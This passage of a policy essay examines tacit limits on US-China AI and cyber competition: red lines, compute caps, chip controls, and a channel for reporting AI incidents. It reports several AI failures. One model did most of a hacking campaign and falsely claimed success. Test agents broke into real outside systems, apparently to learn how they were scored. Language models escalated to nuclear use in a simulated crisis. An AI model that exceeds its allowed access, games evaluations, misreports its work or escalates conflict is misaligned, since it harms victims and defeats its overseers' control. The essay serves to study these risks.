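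Combined with Schelling's account of focal points, these arguments imply that no line in AI development will focus both sides' expectations by itself, though none of the three sources puts it in those terms. AI Frontiers argues that MAIM could work with better observation and clear thresholds for action. The Modern War Institute essay explicitly mentions limited nuclear war and predicts that Cold War thinking about it will remain useful.

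In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long ambiguous period before AI matches human abilities, so faster development could be more stable. A shorter period would reduce the time governments have to misjudge each other, but also the time they have to settle on a limit.

### Red lines and conventions

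Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM already has a usable red line, the intelligence recursion. They think sabotage is clearly justified if a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation without human help. To the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, they reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it proved faster.

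"No fully automated research" is probably the best candidate for a line on development. It is a simple rule, like "no gas". But the human share of the work can shrink gradually, and a laboratory could keep a few researchers on staff for appearances. A gas attack is also obvious to its victims, whereas an outsider would need access to a laboratory's computers to know who was doing the research.

They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Both comparisons are weaker than they seem. A rival gains little from blacking out the United States in peacetime, but it gains a lot from better AI and can do so in small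 steps, so it has far more reason to probe a vague limit. Vague laws work partly because courts decide what they mean, and the United States and China have no court that both would obey.

If words fail, Hendrycks and Khoja think early acts of sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line. Graduated bombing was supposed to do something similar in Vietnam. This idea is also in tension with the original proposal, which recommends some cyberattacks because the victim may mistake them for ordinary technical trouble. A developer who blames a failed training run on a software bug won't know that the sabotage was a warning.

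Their most promising reply is that norms change. Most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They recommend ongoing talks in which states explain how they would respond to particular developments. Schelling's account of the nuclear threshold as a tradition supports them. But a tradition needs time and practice, and the rule against using nuclear weapons stayed the same while governments got used to keeping it. If the first state to cross a line in AI gains a decisive advantage, other states may have no later chance to punish it.

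### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, illustrates how much a convention would have to accomplish. Suppose the United States and China consider a limit of 10²⁷ operations.

The compute cap hardly marks a difference in kind, since a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations is much like one trained with 10²⁷. A state could also stop just below the limit and then improve the model with further training, so the two sides would have to agree on which training counts toward the cap. An official agreement could still give the number some prominence, as governments once did for the 38th parallel.

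The number is also not unique. A 2023 American executive order used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, and the European Union's AI Act used 10²⁵ to identify models that might pose systemic risks. Any power of ten is about as prominent as the next, and the rivals would probably prefer different ones. Only zero clearly stands apart, and neither government would accept it.

The cap's best feature is its visibility, because large data centres are expensive, hot and difficult to hide. But a satellite would have trouble telling what a data centre is doing. One with a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the cap in about 29 days and could serve ordinary customers for the rest of the year. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually check what a data centre is running without revealing its secrets, though AI Frontiers objects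 that the plan depends on tools that did not yet exist.

The cap would also limit capabilities less over time. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that had originally needed eight times as much compute. Rivals are therefore unlikely to arrive at a compute cap through tacit bargaining. They might negotiate one, but that would be a fairly demanding form of arms control, with inspections and regular revisions.

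### The Shenzhen understanding

The United States and China have recently agreed on a simpler rule for the military use of AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

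This is a rule of kind, since some human involvement is obviously different from none. It also extends an existing practice, because both governments had already committed to human control over nuclear decisions. But "major" is a matter of degree, and "involved" could describe an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a list of targets. The Modern War Institute essay cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who complains that such commitments often don't make clear whether they cover the assessment of early warnings or recommendations about targets. The rival cannot easily check any of this from outside. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

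It also does not limit AI development. A state could keep a human in charge of every military operation and still pursue an intelligence recursion. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) explains that the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*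 (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as an interim final rule.

Chip controls create some recognisable lines. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and a named product is easier to identify than a level of capability. But the United States imposes this limit on China and does not observe it itself, so it is not bounded competition. China may even take it as evidence that American aims are unlimited. Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips.

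## Limits on AI-enabled cyber conflict

Compute caps and chip controls restrict what a state has, whereas Schelling noticed that the tacit understandings of the Cold War mostly concerned what the superpowers did with the weapons they had. Fischerkeller (2018) cites some of his examples in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of lines that the Soviets could presumably recognise, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

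Cyber conflict is the closest existing case of this kind of restraint without clear geographic boundaries. States break into each other's networks all the time, mostly without any agreement about what is allowed, and this has not yet escalated into open war. *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) points out that on land, at sea and in the air, borders keep states apart in peacetime and contact is only occasional. Connected networks put rivals in constant contact. An intruder can reach a power company through servers in several other countries, so no border marks where to stop, as the Yalu River did in the Korean War.

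### Agreed competition

States seem to keep their cyber operations below the armed-attack threshold, the point at which an operation does as much harm as an armed attack would. The threshold also matters in law, because a state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe activity below the threshold as "agreed competition", in which states tacitly accept continuous cyber operations. They adapted the idea from Herman Kahn's "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits without fully sharing an understanding of them.

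States agree on less than the term "agreed competition" suggests. Fischerkeller and Harknett think states already understand the outer boundary but are still working out what is acceptable inside it. They do not claim that the United States accepts Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in its elections. States have a reason to stay inside the boundary because many small operations can add up to a strategic gain without a war. Small steps are therefore the normal way to compete in cyberspace, whereas they would wear away a limit on AI development. But the gains and losses accumulate, and Fischerkeller and Harknett warn that a state in decline has a growing incentive to cross the boundary.

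In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a strategy of persistent engagement, which means contesting rivals' operations continuously instead of waiting to retaliate. In a shorter article with the same main title as Fischerkeller's paper, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argue that this helps rivals learn each other's limits through action and reaction. They draw explicitly on Schelling, and Fischerkeller's own paper applies Schelling's work on limited war directly, but distinguishes agreed competition from limited war, which it places above the threshold.

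Fischerkeller also quotes Schelling's requirement that a limit be qualitative. The armed-attack threshold meets it poorly because harm is a matter of degree. Cutting off a city's power for ten minutes is probably not an armed attack, and cutting it off for a month in winter may well be, but there is no clear point between the two where an armed attack begins. "No deaths" would be an easier limit to recognise, although a hacker who disables a hospital cannot be sure of keeping to it.

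Explicit limits have a mixed record in cyber conflict. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither country would steal intellectual property through computer networks for commercial gain. Fischerkeller and Harknett say the pledge failed because Chinese operatives kept stealing American business secrets. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) instead describes a drastic reduction in Chinese theft after sustained American political pressure, citing former officials and the security company FireEye. Both accounts could be true if the theft fell and then rose again. The pledge relied on a difference in kind between stealing for a company and stealing for a government, but a victim who discovers what an intruder took may still not know why.

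### Healey's worry about constant contact

Jason Healey, who helped create the first American military cyber command in 1998, has doubted for years that more operations will make rivals calmer. In *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence*, Healey (2019) contrasted the predictions of hawks and owls. Hawks expected American counter-operations to push adversaries back towards more stable behaviour. Owls admitted that there was no evidence either way, but feared that each counter-operation would provoke more reckless ones.

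Healey now argues, with the political scientist Jack Snyder, that persistent engagement is likely to produce destabilising feedback. Each side thinks its own moves are acceptable and sees the other's as treachery, and each has few other ways to warn its rival that it is going too far. Secrecy makes this worse. Healey and Singh point out in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025) that an attack that seems unprovoked may be a proportionate reply to an operation that only a few officials know about.

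Healey and Snyder give an example of how badly a state can misread its rival. According to American intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he thought the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and the Olympic doping scandal. He may have been responding to actions the American government never took.

Healey and Snyder also distinguish balanced competition, in which neither side seeks overall dominance, from competition for dominance. In a balanced competition, each state may hold back out of prudence, without agreed rules. Rivals competing for dominance need rules more but find them harder to agree on, because they would lose so much by giving way. This is close to Osgood's view that limited aims keep a war limited, though Healey and Snyder do not cite him. They quote a Pentagon official who said the United States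 "must dominate the cyber domain". The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) similarly describes a strategy that treats offensive operations as routine.

Supporters of persistent engagement reply, in *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* (The National Interest), that the escalation critics predicted has not happened. Healey and Snyder answer that after eight years hostile activity has not obviously fallen either. Both seem right so far, since constant contact has not led to war but there is little sign that it has persuaded adversaries to stop.

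### Whether a cyberattack is different in kind

American policy implicitly assumes that the effects of an attack determine how states respond, whether the attacker used computers or missiles. Farrell and Glaser, in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, call this an effects-based logic. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the American public reasons that way.

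The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the attack caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Because each means was paired with each effect, a cyberattack that kills people can be compared with a conventional attack that does the same. The survey measured, among other things, support for retaliatory air strikes.

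Respondents were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*. Marks (2019) reports in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* that in many cases they would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike. If each person judged one version of the scenario, each version had about 110 respondents, enough to detect only fairly large differences between any two.

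This is good evidence for a firebreak, a gap between kinds of conflict that makes escalation from one to the other less likely. But the firebreak depends on whether the means are cyber or physical, while the legal threshold for an armed attack depends on effects. A cyberattack that killed people might therefore cross the legal threshold without leading Americans to support a war. Their reluctance makes escalation less likely, but it also weakens the threat meant to discourage such attacks. Kreps and Schneider concluded that the public resolve needed for deterrence "appears lacking in the cyber domain".

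In a later survey experiment, Leal and Musgrave found no similar break between mild and severe cyberattacks. Support for harsher retaliation rose in a curve as people judged an attack more severe, and Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* quotes their conclusion that "there is no bright line" between the two. The findings are compatible, since people may see hacking and bombing as different in kind but see only differences of degree within hacking. Respondents in both surveys were Americans considering imaginary attacks, so the results don't show how the Chinese leadership would react to a real one.

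The historical record also shows restraint. In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found few aggressive attacks that sought a dramatic, decisive impact. They concluded that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. Healey and Singh's more recent assessment is less reassuring because they find that conflict has steadily intensified within cyberspace, though it has not escalated beyond it.

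Some researchers doubt that cyberspace itself explains why cyber operations have rarely escalated. The major cyber powers have seldom settled their differences by war since the Cold War, so there have been few occasions for a cyber operation to start one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that the effect of a cyber operation depends on the situation. In calm periods it can release pressure by giving leaders an option short of force, but in an acute crisis it is more likely to be destabilising. The most important case is untested, because two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis, as the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes.

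### What AI changes

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude's output also included false claims of success, so the operators could not rely on it without checking.

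The campaign was espionage, which states tolerate under agreed competition, and it stayed well below the armed-attack threshold. AI mainly changed how much a few people could attempt. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that AI may increase the number of attacks more than their severity, and that more attacks make it more likely that one will cross the threshold by accident. If, for illustration, one operation in a thousand did so, a state running 100 operations a year would cross by accident about once in ten years, and a state running 1,000 would do so about once a year.

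AI also speeds up operations, but governments still need time to work out who attacked them and why. While they interpret one intrusion, the rival's systems may carry out hundreds more. A government may then delegate decisions to AI agents because they are faster, even if they are less qualified to judge where the threshold lies.

Attribution could get harder as well. A sophisticated attack used to suggest a state with a large staff, but that inference weakens when a small group can rent or download much of the skill required. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have been watching. Greater doubt about who launched an attack would make retaliation more likely but less severe, if the political scientists Sukin and Hedgecock are right about attacks that a state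 can deny.

Some effects of AI should reduce the danger. Healey and Singh note that AI may help defenders write more secure software and find weaknesses before attackers do. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, it also makes them a more attractive way to retaliate, which could keep a conflict inside cyberspace.

### Actions that no government ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models had information that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic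 concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

None of these intrusions came near the armed-attack threshold, and no government ordered them. The victim of such an intrusion may not be able to tell whether a government was behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had fought off the attack with a Chinese open-source model because safeguards had blocked it from using closed American models (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An outsider who saw only the software on each side could have been wrong about which countries were fighting.

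Tacit bargaining depends on reading a rival's moves as deliberate choices, and accidents make this harder. As a hypothetical example, if a rival deliberately crosses the threshold once in ten years and its systems cross by accident equally often, half of all crossings are deliberate. If accidents rise to one a year, only one crossing in eleven is. At that rate, a government that retaliates every time will usually be punishing an accident, but if it always accepts the excuse, its rival can cross on purpose with little risk of retaliation.

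Even deliberate cyber operations are hard to interpret. Schneider reported that war games had produced no evidence that they work as signals, partly because the target has trouble connecting an action with its effect. This counts against the hope that rivals will learn each other's limits through persistent engagement. The armed-attack threshold may survive without such learning, since each state has its own reasons to avoid war.

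### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

AI could also affect limits by advising the people who decide whether to keep them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

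The percentages below show how often each model reached each level. "Signalling" includes nuclear alerts and posturing, without any use of the weapons.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

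Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the games it played against a copy of itself, so the figures imply tactical nuclear use in 32 of 42 appearances. All-out war occurred in three. In two of those, the accident rule caused it after GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic but less extreme action, and in the third, Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

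The line between conventional and nuclear weapons, Schelling's best example of a limit, did not hold well in these games. A model's past restraint also poorly predicted what it would do next. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. In two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to act on threats just before GPT-5.2 struck.

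This is a reason not to assume that a model advising a government will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Payne also cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. But nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may escalate because it treats the exercise as a game to be won. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. We also cannot estimate from twenty-one games, played by models that have since been replaced, how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, particularly one in which humans make the decisions.

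### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Schelling advised rivals to arrange communication before a crisis, because they might be unable to during one. He also thought talks could help potential enemies understand each other's limits even without a formal agreement. The United States and China have begun to arrange such communication. Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would establish a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

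The agreement to create a channel does not show that one is operating. The White House said that a new Board of Trade, which the two governments also discussed at the summit, had begun work that week, but the AI channel had yet to be set up.

A working channel would address Healey and Snyder's complaint that rivals have few ways to warn each other. It would also let a government explain that an AI system had acted without orders, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. In the coordination experiments that Isoni and colleagues describe, a nonbinding message helped because both players gained by matching. Here the sender may gain by lying, so the government would need to support its claim with action, such as shutting down the system, sharing its records or helping to repair the damage. It would also have to learn of the incident in time. In the 2026 incidents,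 AI systems broke out during tests run by companies, so an early warning to Beijing would depend on an American laboratory noticing the intrusion and telling Washington.
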